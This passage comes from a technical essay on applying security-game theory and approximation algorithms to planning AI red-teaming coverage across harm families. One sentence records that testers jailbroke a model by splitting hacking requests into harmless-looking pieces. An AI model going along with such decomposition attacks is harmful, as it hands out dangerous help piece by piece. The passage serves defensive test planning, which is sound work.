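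Some plans are easier to solve than the table suggests. Suppose each tester needs a week to move between neighbouring harm domains, and the developer plans 12 weeks of work. Each tester's rota covers 12 combinations of domain and week, far more than three. But a rota is a path through a grid of domains and weeks, and standard network-flow methods can find the paths with the most total weight. *A Polynomial Time Algorithm for Spatio-Temporal Security Games* (2017) gives an exact algorithm for a related problem, in which patrols move between numbered positions to protect moving targets.

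Allocation problems can also be hard to solve exactly when a target needs several resources at once. Airport screening may need several machines to check one passenger, and red-teaming a biology domain may need a biologist, a jailbreak specialist and a translator at the same time. Choosing which teams to form is then a packing problem, which is NP-hard in general, even though each domain is a single target.

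### An easy game with a hard best response

Xu's theorem covers all the games that share a set of allocations, whatever their payoffs, so a particular game can still be easy to solve. Xu's example is a network in which every pair of points is linked. The links are the targets, all worth the same, and a guard at a point protects every link that meets there.

In red-teaming terms, the points might be ten attack techniques and the links the 45 ways of combining two of them. A specialist in one technique can test all nine combinations that include it. With three specialists to assign, the best plan is to choose three techniques at random, with equal chances. Any three specialists cover exactly 24 combinations, so this plan gives each combination a coverage of 24/45, or about 53%, and no plan can do better for every combination.

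The best-response problem for the same network is NP-hard when the number of techniques and specialists can grow. If combinations have different weights, finding the specialists who cover the most weight is a general covering problem, and the symmetry no longer helps. A developer would rarely find 45 kinds of attack equally harmful, so the symmetry shortcut is mostly of theoretical interest.

### Exact solutions at the size of a testing plan

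NP-hardness describes how the work grows as problems get larger, and red-teaming plans can be small. Anthropic's September system card for Fable 5.1 covered 16 policy areas. Those areas have only 2^16, or 65,536, subsets that a plan could cover, however many testers and suites there are. A computer can find the achievable subsets by adding testers one at a time and recording every subset they could cover together. With ten testers and 40 possible suites for each, this takes at most about 26 million steps, or around a second on a laptop. After that, finding a best response means scanning a list of at most 65,536 entries.

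A somewhat larger plan, with 30 families, 40 suites and eight interchangeable testers, is still manageable. There are about 77 million ways to choose the suites, and a computer can check them all each time it computes a best response. Checking every option becomes infeasible when the developer divides the families more finely. Treating each of 16 areas in seven languages as a separate family gives 112 families and about 5 × 10^33 possible sets of families.

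Exact solvers for problems of that size are designed to rule out most allocations without evaluating each one. Many use mixed-integer programs, which are linear programs with some variables restricted to whole numbers, such as 1 if a tester runs a suite and 0 if not. Branch and bound solves such a program by fixing one decision at a time. Before exploring a branch, it calculates an optimistic estimate of the best result there, and it discards the branch if it has already found an allocation at least as good as that estimate.

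Column generation works like the loop in the two-tester example. It starts with a few allocations and adds new ones only when they would improve the lottery. Branch and price combines column generation with branch and bound. Clanin and Bhattacharya describe one such solver, ASPEN, developed in 2010 for games like the air marshals', with schedules of any size. ASPEN uses ORIGAMI, the fast algorithm for single-target testers, to decide which branches to explore and to compute the optimistic estimates. They report that ASPEN was much faster than earlier methods.

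If the attacker also has too many options to list, a solver can use a double-oracle algorithm, which builds up a short list of options for each side. *An Iterative Security Game for Computing Robust and Adaptive Network Flows* (2019) describes earlier work that solved network security games with this method. The algorithm would suit jailbreaks that take several steps, where the number of possible routes grows quickly.

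None of these methods has a useful upper limit on its running time. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* notes that the usual mixed-integer approaches rely on heuristics and have no provable guarantee of speed. Two plans of the same size can take very different times to solve, so a developer would have to run a solver on its own problem to see how long it takes.

Published results still give a rough idea of how much the difficulty varies. Korzhyk timed an algorithm that finds a Nash equilibrium in an easy case, where each tester covers one target and both sides have 10 to 70 resources. It solved random games with up to 300 targets in under a second on average. For harder problems, Sinha, Schlenker and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Practical Scalability for Stackelberg Security Games* that existing methods could not yet solve the real air marshal and passenger screening problems satisfactorily.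 They proposed an approximate method that ran up to 1,000 times faster and lost about 5% of solution quality.

A plan with a few dozen families and testers is much closer to the easy problems than the hard ones. If each tester takes one family, the computation is trivial. If suites overlap, an exact solver can probably still solve the problem, though nobody seems to have published timings for red-teaming plans. Errors in the payoffs are likely to matter more than a slightly suboptimal solution. In the original worked example, misjudging the loss from drugs made the developer's loss about 13% higher than necessary. Ten more hours estimating how harmful each family is could easily help more than ten hours improving the solver.

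### Budgets measured in hours

Red-teaming budgets often come in hours, which are easier to divide than people. In *Catcher-Evader Games*, Li, Conitzer and Korzhyk (2016) use a model in which each side splits a resource across sites. They mostly interpret the fractions as probabilities, but the arithmetic is the same if the fractions are shares of a tester's time. If protection grows in proportion to the hours spent, the developer can use the linear program's solution directly as the plan, without rosters or a lottery. If extra hours bring diminishing returns, as in the previous section, the zero-sum problem is convex and standard software can still solve it.

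The difficulty returns if a partly finished job has no value. Suppose hacking takes 60 hours to test, fraud 40 and drugs 30, and the developer has 70 hours. If partial work counts in proportion, the best plan spends about 44 hours on hacking, 19 on fraud and 7 on drugs, for an expected loss of 1.57. If only finished jobs count, the developer can test either hacking alone or fraud and drugs together. In the best lottery, the developer tests hacking two-thirds of the time, and the expected loss rises to 2. Part of the increase comes from the ten hours that go unused whenever the developer tests hacking.

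Choosing which jobs to finish within a budget is the knapsack problem, and Xu notes that security games with this structure are NP-hard. A developer who plans in whole hours can still solve the problem exactly. A computer fills in a table of the best total weight for every number of hours up to the budget, considering one more family at a time. For 30 families and 1,000 hours, the table has about 30,000 entries. The method becomes slow only if the budget is divided into an enormous number of units.

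### Attackers who strike several families at once

The results so far assume that the attacker picks one family. A person with an automated tool could attack several, which can change the best allocation. Suppose that in the original example with one tester, the losses from separate attacks add up. The lottery that tests hacking two-thirds of the time and fraud one-third is still the best plan against an attacker who strikes two families, with an expected loss of 4. Testing hacking every time is better against an attacker who strikes all three, with an expected loss of 5 instead of the lottery's 6. The developer can't influence which families this attacker chooses, so the tester should go wherever testing prevents the most harm.

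Korzhyk found that allowing several attacks also makes finding a Nash equilibrium and finding a Stackelberg strategy differ in difficulty, though they are equally hard with a single attack. A Nash equilibrium is easy to compute if each tester covers one family and losses and gains add up across attacks. The algorithm starts with no testers and gradually adds capacity, adjusting both sides' strategies to keep them in equilibrium. The work grows with the square of the number of families.

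Finding the best commitment is NP-hard, even with one tester. In Korzhyk's proof, each family needs a certain amount of coverage before the attacker would rather use that attack on something harmless, and diverting the attacker prevents a certain loss to the developer. One tester provides a single unit of coverage to divide among the families, so choosing which ones to make unattractive is another knapsack problem. The proof depends on an attacker whose goals are not exactly opposed to the developer's. In a zero-sum game, the best commitment and the Nash strategy are the same, so the easy algorithm finds both.

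The problem also becomes harder to solve exactly as the attacker can strike more targets at once. *Security Game with Non-additive Utilities and Multiple Attacker Resources* (Wang and Shroff, 2017) extends Xu's equivalence to attackers who can strike up to a fixed number of targets. The developer can then solve one linear program for each set of targets the attacker might choose. There are 4,060 ways to choose three families out of 30, which is manageable, but about 155 million ways to choose 15.

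Wang and Shroff also consider attacks whose combined damage is not the sum of their separate damages. In their example, an attacker tries to break up a network of 20 points. Removing either point of one pair does 39 units of damage, but removing both cuts the network in half and does 238. For a second pair, the figures are 75 and 142. A defender who added up the separate damages would protect the first pair 34% of the time, compared with 63% for one who used the true combined damage.

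Jailbreaks can combine in the same way. Help with finding a software flaw and help with turning it into a working attack may each do little harm, but together they could do serious harm. The contractors who tested Fable 5.1 relied on this when they split hacking tasks into harmless-looking pieces. With combined effects, the best-response problem has weights on pairs of families as well as on single ones, and it becomes NP-hard in general as soon as the attacker can strike two targets, even if each tester covers only one family. Wang and Shroff identify some exceptions, including certain networks where each target interacts with only a few others.

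A developer with 30 families and ten interchangeable testers could still compute the best allocation, since there are only about 30 million to compare. Making the estimates would be more work, because 30 families form 435 pairs, and someone would have to judge for each pair how much more harm the two attacks could do together than separately.

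## What approximation guarantees promise in zero-sum games

With 112 attack families, such as 16 policy areas in seven languages, an exact solver may take too long. Even if the test suites overlap, a simple algorithm can find an allocation that provably reaches a fixed fraction of the best possible value. Solving the game is as hard as finding a best response to given weights. Xu notes that when suites overlap, this best-response problem becomes maximum weighted coverage, which means choosing a limited number of suites that together cover as much weight as possible.

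### The greedy algorithm

The greedy algorithm starts with an empty plan and keeps adding the suite that most increases the total weight covered, until the budget runs out. With 40 suites and time for eight, it evaluates a suite at most 320 times, while there are about 77 million ways to choose the eight.

Greedy selection can miss the best plan. Suppose eight families have equal weight and the developer can run two of three suites. Suite A covers families 1 to 4, suite B covers 5 to 8, and suite C covers 1, 2, 5 and 6. Running A and B covers all eight families. But each suite covers four families on its own, so the algorithm may pick C first. Either remaining suite then adds only two more, for a total of six.

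With two suites, greedy never does worse than this. Suppose the best k suites cover a total weight of W, and greedy has covered a weight of c so far. Adding all k of the best suites would bring the total to at least W, so at least one of them must add (W − c)/k or more. Each pick therefore closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap. After k picks, greedy has covered at least

[1 − (1 − 1/k)^k] W.

The greedy algorithm's guarantee is 75% of the optimum for two suites, 66% for eight and 64% for 20. As the number of suites, k, grows, the guarantee falls towards 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. If the best 20 suites cover a weight of 80, greedy will find 20 that cover at least 51.

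The proof relies on diminishing returns (submodularity), meaning that a suite never adds more to a larger plan than to a smaller one. The guarantee therefore still holds if a second red team finds some of what the first one missed. For instance, if two teams each close half of a family's remaining weaknesses, coverage is 50% after the first team and 75% after the second.

Other limits on the plan can weaken the greedy algorithm's guarantee. Suppose one tester can work on hacking or fraud and another only on hacking. The algorithm may assign hacking to the first tester, which leaves the second with nothing to add. If the two families have equal weight, the plan covers half of what it could. Budgets in hours can reduce coverage even more. A one-hour job that covers 2 units of weight covers more per hour than a 100-hour job that covers 100. But a developer with 100 hours who takes the small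 job first no longer has time for the large one, and covers 2 units instead of 100. Kawase and Sumita (2018), in *Randomized Strategies for Robust Combinatorial Optimization*, cite more elaborate algorithms that restore the 1 − 1/e guarantee in both situations.

### Why no fast algorithm can promise more

Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e of the optimum for maximum coverage, unless P = NP. As *Tight Approximation Bounds for Maximum Multi-Coverage* (2019) explains, the result follows from a limit on set cover, the problem of covering every family with as few suites as possible. If k suites are enough to cover n families, the greedy algorithm may need about k ln n suites, and no fast algorithm can guarantee substantially fewer.

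Suppose an algorithm could always cover 70% of what the best k suites cover. If k suites could cover all of a developer's families, the developer could run the algorithm repeatedly, each time on the families still uncovered. Each batch of k suites would leave at most 30% of the remaining families uncovered. The developer would need about 0.83 k ln n suites, which beats the limit for set cover. The same argument rules out any fixed percentage above 1 − 1/e.

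Suites with more structure allow better guarantees. In the earlier plan, each target combines two attack techniques, and a specialist in either one can test it. For this problem, Manurangsi (2018), in *A Note on Max k-Vertex Cover*, gives a polynomial-time algorithm that guarantees 92% of the optimum. No polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than 94.4% unless P = NP. That limit depended on the Unique Games Conjecture until October 2026, when OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture, as Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse*.

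If there are only a few specialists, a developer can get even closer to the optimum. Manurangsi proves that some near-optimal plan always uses only the techniques with the most total weight. With three specialists and 1,000 techniques, considering only the top 33 guarantees 90% of the optimum and cuts the number of possible plans from 166 million to 5,456. A 99% guarantee requires the top 303 techniques and about 4.6 million plans, which a computer can still check.

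### From a greedy reply to a lottery

Greedy produces a single allocation for given weights, but the developer needs a lottery that protects every family reasonably well. The multiplicative weights method builds one by playing the game repeatedly against a simulated attacker:

1. Give every family the same weight.
2. Use greedy to choose an allocation for the current weights, and record it.
3. Reduce each family's weight according to how well that allocation protects it. Rescale the weights to add up to 1, and return to step 2.

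After T rounds, the developer's strategy is to draw one of the recorded allocations at random.

To see what this lottery guarantees, let u_i(S) be the developer's payoff, assumed for now to lie between 0 and 1, when it uses allocation S and the attacker chooses family i. Let v be the minimax value, and let α be the fraction of the best response's payoff that the algorithm guarantees, such as 1 − 1/e for greedy. The best lottery earns at least v whichever family the attacker chooses, so it earns at least v on average under any weights on the families. Some allocation in that lottery does at least as well as this average, so the algorithm's reply to the weights in each round is worth at least αv.

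This bounds the weighted average over families, but an attacker will pick the worst-protected one. Suppose step 3 multiplies the weight of family i by e^(−η u_i(S)), where η is a small step size. Before any rescaling, the total weight starts at n, the number of families. If the reply in round t is worth p_t on average, a standard inequality shows that the total shrinks to at most e^(−η p_t + η²/8) of its previous size. Family i's own weight, e raised to −η times its total payoff, can't exceed the total weight. Taking logarithms and choosing the best η gives, for every family i,

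average of u_i over the T rounds ≥ αv − √(ln n / 2T).

In other words, the simulated attacker keeps shifting weight to any family that greedy neglects, until greedy can't do well without covering it.

With 30 families, about 17,000 rounds reduce the error term to 0.01. At 320 evaluations a round, that is about 5.4 million evaluations, which a computer can do quickly. With 300 families, it would take only about 28,500 rounds. There may be thousands of recorded allocations, but Kawase and Sumita point out that a final linear program can reduce the lottery to at most one allocation per family without lowering its guaranteed value.

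The method can also correct greedy's mistakes. In the example with eight families, suppose greedy picks C and A in the first round, leaving families 7 and 8 uncovered. Those two keep their full weight while the other six lose some. B then covers the most weight, and A adds the most to it, so greedy picks A and B in every round from the second on. After 100 rounds, the lottery covers families 7 and 8 with probability 99% and the rest with certainty, though the proof guarantees only 75% of the optimum.

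Xu left open how approximate best responses relate to approximate solutions of the game. For zero-sum games, the derivation establishes the direction a developer needs, and other researchers had already used it. *Randomized Sensing in Adversarial Environments* (2011), by Krause, Roper and Golovin, combines game theory with submodular optimisation to decide how to operate sensors that guard infrastructure. Their algorithm, RSense, guarantees near-optimal lotteries whenever extra sensing has diminishing returns in each scenario, and they evaluated it on two real sensing problems. *Solving Zero-sum Games using Best Response Oracles with Applications to Search Games* (2017) gives a self-contained proof for any α.

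Simulating the attacker requires a list of all its options, but jailbreaks that combine several steps may have too many routes to list. *Equilibrium Computation and Robust Optimization in Zero Sum Games with Submodular Structure* (2017) extends the approach to such attackers, including in network security games, provided a suitable algorithm can find the attacker's best reply. It reports that the method handled much larger instances than earlier methods did. Its guarantee does not cover cases where the attacker's best reply is too hard to compute exactly.

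### Large payoffs and negative ones

If payoffs run from 0 to M, the error term becomes M√(ln n / 2T), so it grows with the largest payoff. Suppose protecting the biology domain is worth 1,000 to the developer, while the minimax value is 1 because some less serious families are hard to cover. An error of 1% of the largest payoff is 10, which is ten times the minimax value and makes the guarantee useless. Reducing the error to 1% of the minimax value would take 17 billion rounds with 30 families. Kawase and Sumita solve this problem by capping each payoff at a suitable level during the simulation, which keeps the number of rounds manageable.

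Payoffs must also be non-negative for the ratio to make sense. If the best allocation has an expected loss of 2, then 63% of that is a loss of 1.26, which is smaller than any allocation can achieve. The ratio can also fail when payoffs include both gains and losses. Suppose the developer gets 1 if the attacked family is covered and −1 if it isn't. Coverage of 75% on every family gives an expected payoff of 0.5, but 63% of that coverage gives about −0.05, which isn't a positive share of the optimum.

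A developer that thinks in losses can add a constant to every payoff to make them all non-negative, but the ratio then depends on the constant. In the worked example with losses of 6, 3 and 2, the best allocation has an expected loss of 2. Adding 6 to every payoff turns this into a gain of 4. The guaranteed 63% of that is 2.53, which means a loss of up to 3.47. Always testing hacking would lose only 3. Adding 100 instead would allow a loss of 38, although no attack in the example can cost more than 6. (Greedy would actually solve this game almost exactly, because one tester covers one family. The numbers only show what the ratio would permit.)

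The most useful choice is to add the largest possible loss, L_max. Apart from the small error term, the guarantee then becomes

expected loss ≤ α × optimal loss + (1 − α) × L_max.

With the greedy algorithm, the developer's loss might therefore be as high as 63% of the minimum possible loss plus 37% of the loss from the worst uncovered attack. When the minimum is small, the second term makes up nearly all of this bound.

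### How much loss the ratio allows

Suppose every uncovered attack causes a loss of 1, so the expected loss is the probability that the attacked family is uncovered. The table shows what a 63% guarantee allows when the optimum covers every family equally.

| Coverage at the optimum | Guaranteed coverage | Uncovered at the optimum | Uncovered under the guarantee | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
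| 0.50 | 0.316 | 0.50 | 0.684 | 1.4 times |
| 0.75 | 0.474 | 0.25 | 0.526 | 2.1 times |
| 0.90 | 0.569 | 0.10 | 0.431 | 4.3 times |
| 0.99 | 0.626 | 0.01 | 0.374 | 37 times |
| 1.00 | 0.632 | 0 | 0.368 | No finite multiple |

If the best lottery covers each attack family with probability 0.99, it lets through 10 attacks in 1,000, while the guarantee allows 374. In that worst case, the developer keeps 63% of the protection, but its losses are 37 times as high. The guarantee therefore allows the largest relative increase in losses when the best lottery's coverage is highest. If the best lottery covers each family only half the time, the guarantee allows coverage to fall to 0.316, which multiplies losses by only about 1.4.

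Switching to a different algorithm would not give a useful bound on the ratio of the loss to the optimal loss. An algorithm that guaranteed a loss of at most 1,000 times the optimum, for example, would have to find a plan with no loss whenever one existed. As the previous section explained, deciding whether such a plan exists is NP-hard for suites of three families.

Randomising doesn't get around Feige's limit either. His proof constructs collections of suites in which either some k suites cover every family or no k suites cover much more than 63% of the families. The minimax value is 1 in the first case and at most about 0.63 in the second, because the attacker can pick a family at random. An algorithm that always reached more than 63% of the minimax value could therefore tell the two cases apart, which is NP-hard.

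Better approximation ratios reduce the share that could be left uncovered. If the optimum leaves 0.01 uncovered, an algorithm that guarantees 92% of the optimal coverage, like Manurangsi's for pairs of techniques, would leave at most 0.089. If suites don't overlap and the only difficulty is fitting jobs into a budget of hours, Kawase and Sumita's method can get as close to the optimum as the developer likes. At 99%, it would leave at most about 0.02 uncovered, which is still about twice what the optimum leaves.

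Running more suites also strengthens the guarantee. Each greedy pick narrows the gap to the coverage of the best k suites, so m picks cover at least 1 − e^(−m/k) of what those k suites can. Doubling the number of suites raises the guarantee to 86%, tripling it gives 95%, and reaching 99% takes about 4.6 times as many. If a developer compares itself with a lottery that covers 0.99, doubling the number of suites would reduce the uncovered share that the guarantee allows from 0.374 to 0.144. This may be practical when automated tools run the suites, but much less so when each one needs a biologist for a week.

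### How far real plans fall short

Greedy often does much better than its worst-case guarantee, and in some plans it provably loses nothing. One example has seven families and seven suites of three, arranged so that every pair of families appears together in exactly one suite. With time for two suites, any choice covers five families, and the best lottery gives each family coverage of 5/7. Whatever the weights, greedy's first suite covers at least 3/7 of the total weight, and its second covers at least half of the rest. Together they cover at least 5/7, so multiplicative weights will find a lottery as good as the best one, apart from the small error. The general guarantee for two suites is only 75% of the best lottery's coverage.

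Published tests on other problems are mostly encouraging, though few report how far the result was from the true optimum. The 5% loss that Sinha and colleagues reported is only a rough guide here, because their method isn't a greedy coverage algorithm. Nobody seems to have published such measurements for red-teaming plans.

A developer can instead bound the gap for its own plan. Any set of attack weights gives an upper limit on the minimax value, because no plan can guarantee more than the best response to those weights achieves. After the multiplicative weights run, the developer can average the simulated attacker's weights over all rounds and use an exact solver to find the best response to that average. This requires one hard calculation instead of thousands. Suppose the best response covers 80% of the weight, and the lottery gives every family at least 76% coverage. The lottery is then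 within 5% of the best possible value, even if the general guarantee is weaker.

If even one exact calculation takes too long, the developer can use a faster check. For given weights, the best k suites can't cover more than the greedy plan covers plus the k largest amounts that other suites would still add to it. In the example with eight families, the greedy plan covered six and the omitted suite would add two, so the limit is eight. The developer can see from this gap that the plan might be poor, and in this case it is. The same check often shows that a greedy plan is close to the best.

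These checks measure only the loss from the algorithm. Wrong payoffs and incomplete repairs can easily cause a larger loss than a 5% gap in the allocation.

### When the attacker sees the allocation

The guarantees so far are averages over the developer's random draw of an allocation, so they fail against an attacker who learns by probing which allocation was drawn. Kawase and Sumita note that in the simplest case, where a defender can protect one of two targets, a random choice guarantees 1/2 on average and a fixed choice guarantees nothing.

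The developer then needs one fixed plan that protects the least-protected family as well as possible. *Robust Submodular Observation Selection* (Krause, McMahan and colleagues, 2008) studies this kind of problem for tasks such as choosing where to take environmental measurements when several objectives matter. It shows that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the optimum unless P = NP.

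The earlier coverage case, with 30 families and time for ten suites that cover three each, shows why. A fixed plan scores 1 if it covers every family and 0 if it leaves any out, since the attacker will find the gap. An algorithm that guaranteed even a millionth of the optimum would have to score above zero whenever a plan covering every family existed. It would therefore have to find such a plan, which is NP-hard.

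A larger budget changes this. Krause and colleagues' SATURATE algorithm can choose a larger set, and it does at least as well as the best set of the original size. When the targets are families that a suite either covers or doesn't, the budget has to grow by a factor of 1 + ln d, where d is the number of families in the largest suite. With suites of three families, the factor is about 2.1, so if ten suites can cover all 30 families, SATURATE will cover them with at most 21. With suites of five, the factor is 2.6.

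SATURATE sets a target level of protection and counts each family's protection only up to that level. It adds suites greedily until every family reaches the target. If this takes more than the enlarged budget, it lowers the target, and otherwise it tries a higher one. A greedy algorithm that tried to raise the minimum directly would often have no basis for choosing a suite, because when two families are uncovered, covering one of them leaves the minimum at zero. The sum of the capped values does increase at that step, and it stops increasing for a family once that family reaches the target.

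This kind of guarantee limits the remaining loss directly. If the best ten-suite plan covers everything, so does SATURATE's larger plan, whereas a 63% guarantee would allow a loss of 0.37. But the developer has to run the extra suites. If it has time for only ten, its plan is guaranteed only to do as well as the best four-suite plan. Four suites of three families each cover at most 12 of the 30 families, so the worst-protected family under that plan has no protection and the guarantee is worthless.

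Simpler methods can still work well. *Robust Subset Selection by Greedy and Evolutionary Pareto Optimization* (2022) tested algorithms on choosing a set of people to spread a message widely under several possible conditions. Greedy did about as well as SATURATE in less time. An evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly modifies a population of candidate plans, did better than both when given more time. The paper also describes a version of greedy whose guarantee depends on how closely the objectives are related. In red-teaming, testing for ransomware could also help with data theft, but hacking and biology have much less in common, so a plan that does well on one could easily neglect the other.

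Fixed plans can also have a useful approximation ratio if each family's protection builds up from many small pieces of work. *An Asymptotically Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Multiobjective Submodular Maximization at Scale* (2025) treats each step of building a plan as a small zero-sum game and uses multiplicative weights to identify which objectives need attention. Its guarantee approaches 1 − 1/e when the budget is large compared with the number of objectives. A developer dividing 1,000 hours among 16 harm domains is closer to meeting this condition than one choosing ten suites to cover 30 families. A few badly chosen hours still leave every domain with some protection, but one badly chosen suite can leave a family completely open.

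## Allocating when the attacker's payoffs are unknown

In a zero-sum game, the commitment that minimizes a developer's worst-case loss is also its best commitment. Minimizing worst-case loss and finding the best commitment become separate goals when attackers want something other than what the developer fears. The developer can still use its own losses alone to calculate a loss bound, which limits its expected loss whatever attackers want. But it needs to know quite a lot about what attackers gain to find a near-optimal commitment, which does almost as well as the best Stackelberg commitment against the attackers it actually faces.

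### Three plans for the same tester

This example has the same three families and one tester, but the attacker and developer now value the families differently. The attacker gains 6 from an uncovered attack in the hacking family, 3 in fraud and 2 in drugs, while the developer loses 3, 6 and 2 respectively.

The developer's best commitment is to cover hacking with probability 2/3 and fraud with probability 1/3. Every family is then worth 2 to the attacker. Under the usual tie-breaking rule, the attacker picks hacking, and the developer loses 3 × 1/3 = 1. The plan works by leaving hacking just attractive enough that the attacker chooses it over fraud.

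If the attacker's gain from fraud is really 3.1, fraud is worth 2.07 to the attacker and hacking is still worth 2. The attacker switches to fraud, and an error of about 3% in one estimate quadruples the developer's loss to 6 × 2/3 = 4. Moving slightly away from the tie, to coverage of 0.66 for hacking and 0.34 for fraud, raises the loss by only 0.02 if the estimates are right, but the attacker still switches to fraud once the gain from it exceeds about 3.09.

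Alternatively, the developer can ignore the attacker's gains and minimise its own largest expected loss. The formula from the first worked example gives coverage of 1/3 on hacking and 2/3 on fraud. The developer's expected loss is then 2 whichever of the three families the attacker chooses, so the attacker's preferences don't affect it.

A third plan uses rough knowledge of the attacker's payoffs. Suppose the developer knows that the attacker gains between 5 and 7 from hacking, between 2.5 and 3.5 from fraud, and 2 from drugs. With coverage of 0.58 on hacking and 0.42 on fraud, hacking is worth at least 2.10 to the attacker, fraud at most 2.03, and drugs 2. The attacker therefore chooses hacking throughout those ranges, and the developer loses 1.26.

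| Coverage of hacking, fraud, drugs | Loss if gains are 6, 3, 2 | Loss if fraud gains 3.1 | Worst loss for any attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.58, 0.42, 0 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 3.48 |
| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The stakes grow as the two sides' interests diverge. Suppose there are two families, the attacker gains 10 from the first and 1 from the second, and the developer loses 1 and 100. The developer's best commitment covers the first family with probability 10/11, which leaves the attacker indifferent between the two. The developer's expected loss is then 0.09 if the attacker chooses the first family, but 91 if it chooses the second. If the developer plans using only its own losses, its expected loss is at most 0.99 whichever family the attacker chooses.

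A theorem by Bulinski and colleagues suggests that such drops are usually large in general games. They fix the follower's payoffs and draw the leader's at random from −W to W. For large W, the probability that the best commitment is mixed and a bad tie-break lowers the leader's payoff by at most Δ is at most a constant times Δ/W. The examples above show that large drops can also occur in security games.

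### Why a loss bound needs no attacker payoffs

The linear program for zero-sum games, which Xu writes for any set of feasible allocations, contains only the developer's own payoffs. Its bound therefore holds against an irrational or misinformed attacker, or a mixture of attackers with different aims.

The multiplicative weights method from the previous section gives an approximate solution whose bound also holds whatever the real attacker's gains are. The method simulates an attacker, but it uses only the developer's payoffs and guarantees the bound for every family separately. The bound can be as weak as it was in zero-sum games, but a developer with overlapping test suites can still compute a plan and a valid limit on its losses without knowing what attackers want.

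### Why a near-optimal commitment needs them

Each of the linear programs for finding the best commitment includes constraints that make one family the attacker's best target. These constraints depend on the attacker's gains, so a developer who does not know the gains cannot predict which family the attacker will choose in response to its plan.

These constraints also cause trouble for approximate solvers. A standard way to handle a constraint is to add a penalty for violating it to the objective. In the program for hacking, let λ be the penalty per unit of violation for the constraint that hacking must be worth at least as much to the attacker as fraud. Full coverage of hacking saves the developer 3 but lowers the attacker's payoff from hacking by 6, so its weight becomes 3 − 6λ. Full coverage of fraud lowers the attacker's payoff from fraud by 3, so its weight is 3λ. Both weights are 1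 at the correct λ, which is 1/3. But a solver has to search for that value, and if it tries λ = 1, the weights are −3 for hacking and 3 for fraud.

Covering a family with a negative weight makes the plan worse. The greedy algorithm's proof assumes that adding a suite never reduces the total, but a suite that covers both hacking and a family with a smaller positive weight can reduce it. Ratios also lose their meaning. For example, if the best allocation covers 10 units of positive weight and 9 of negative weight, its total is 1, while an allocation that covers 63% of the positive weight and all the negative weight has a total of −2.7.

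If testers can leave families out of a suite, the solver can drop those with negative weights and use greedy on the rest. But the ratio then applies to a weighted total, while the attacker's choice depends on each constraint separately. In the example, if an approximate solver falls 1% short on fraud, covering it with probability 0.33 instead of 1/3, fraud is worth 2.01 to the attacker, who switches to it, and the developer loses 4.02. With the plan based on the developer's own losses, a 1% shortfall on fraud raises the loss only from 2 to 2.04.

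Xu's theorem that Stackelberg commitments are no harder to compute than best responses is about exact solvers. It doesn't guarantee that an algorithm that finds responses worth 63% of the best response's value can be used to find a commitment worth 63% of the optimal one.

### Several types of attacker

A developer might know which kinds of attacker it faces, and roughly how common each is, but not which will come next. Game theorists call each possible set of attacker payoffs a type. Suppose some attackers have the gains above (6, 3 and 2), and the rest want to do the developer as much harm as possible, so their gains are 3, 6 and 2.

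With coverage of 2/3 on hacking and 1/3 on fraud, the developer loses 1 against the first type of attacker and 4 against the second. With 1/3 on hacking and 2/3 on fraud, it loses 2 against either type. If 80% of attackers are of the first type, the first plan, which steers them towards hacking, loses 1.6 on average and is the best available. If only half are, it loses 2.5, and the developer should use the second plan, which is based on its own losses. The two plans are equally good when two-thirds of attackers are of the first type. A developer with one estimate of the attacker's gains can use the same arithmetic to work out how much to trust it.

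The calculation grows quickly with the number of attacker types. The developer can solve a linear program for each combination of families the types might choose. With 30 families, there are 900 combinations for two types and about 590 trillion for ten.

Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala (2009) showed that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a fraction of the optimum much larger than one divided by the number of types. A simple method achieves about that much when payoffs are non-negative. The developer finds the best commitment against each type alone, multiplies its value by how common that type is, and picks the commitment with the highest product. With ten types, this guarantees a tenth of the optimum. If the developer instead wants to do as well as possible against whichever type turns out worst, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any fraction of the optimum.

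These results are for general games, in which the payoffs can follow any pattern. Security games have more structure, because coverage always helps the defender and hurts the attacker, but Li and colleagues prove that finding the best commitment against several attacker types is still strongly NP-hard. This holds even when each tester covers one family and each attacker strikes one. "Strongly" means that the problem remains hard when the numbers in it are small, which rules out methods like the table of hours used earlier for budgets.

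Their proof turns a logical formula into a security game. For each variable there are two families, one for the variable and one for its negation, and covering a family fully stands for making that statement false. There is also a bonus family, where an attack benefits the developer, and a penalty family, where an attack is disastrous. The attacker types check the developer's plan in three ways:

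- Counting types choose between one variable family and the bonus family. They go to the bonus only if the developer covers the variable family with certainty.
- Paired types go to the penalty family if the developer gives any coverage to both a variable and its negation.
- Clause types go to the penalty family if every statement in their clause has some coverage, which would make the clause false.

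A formula with three variables and three clauses becomes a game with eight families, three testers and 12 equally likely types. The developer can reach an expected payoff of 1/4 exactly when some choice of true and false satisfies the formula. Attackers this contrived are unlikely to appear in practice, and the theorem leaves open how close to the optimum a fast algorithm could get in security games. But it shows that the difficulty can come entirely from the attackers, since the same testers and families would be easy to handle with a single type.

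Li and colleagues also give an algorithm for finding a Nash equilibrium against several attacker types. It needed few iterations in their experiments, but they could not prove that it always runs in polynomial time. *Open problem* (Conitzer, 2026), a note originally prepared for a 2015 research programme, still lists the question as open. Conitzer points out that this reverses the usual pattern for two-player games given as a table of payoffs, where the best commitment is easy to compute and a Nash equilibrium is believed to be hard. When attackers have learned the testing policy, the Nash algorithm may be a poor substitute for computing the best commitment, because the two solutions generally differ once there are several types.

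### Payoffs known to within a range

To use types, the developer must list every set of payoffs it considers possible. Experts may find it easier to give a range for each payoff. Letchford and colleagues show that planning for the worst case within such ranges is also NP-hard in general games, but the problem is much easier in simple security games.

*Security Games with Interval Uncertainty* (Kiekintveld, Islam and Kreinovich, 2013) gives a fast algorithm for interchangeable testers who each cover one family. It finds the plan whose worst-case result is best over all attacker payoffs within the ranges, to any accuracy the developer chooses. The running time grows with the square of the number of families multiplied by the number of times the algorithm halves its search range. For 112 families and 20 halvings, that is about 250,000 simple steps.

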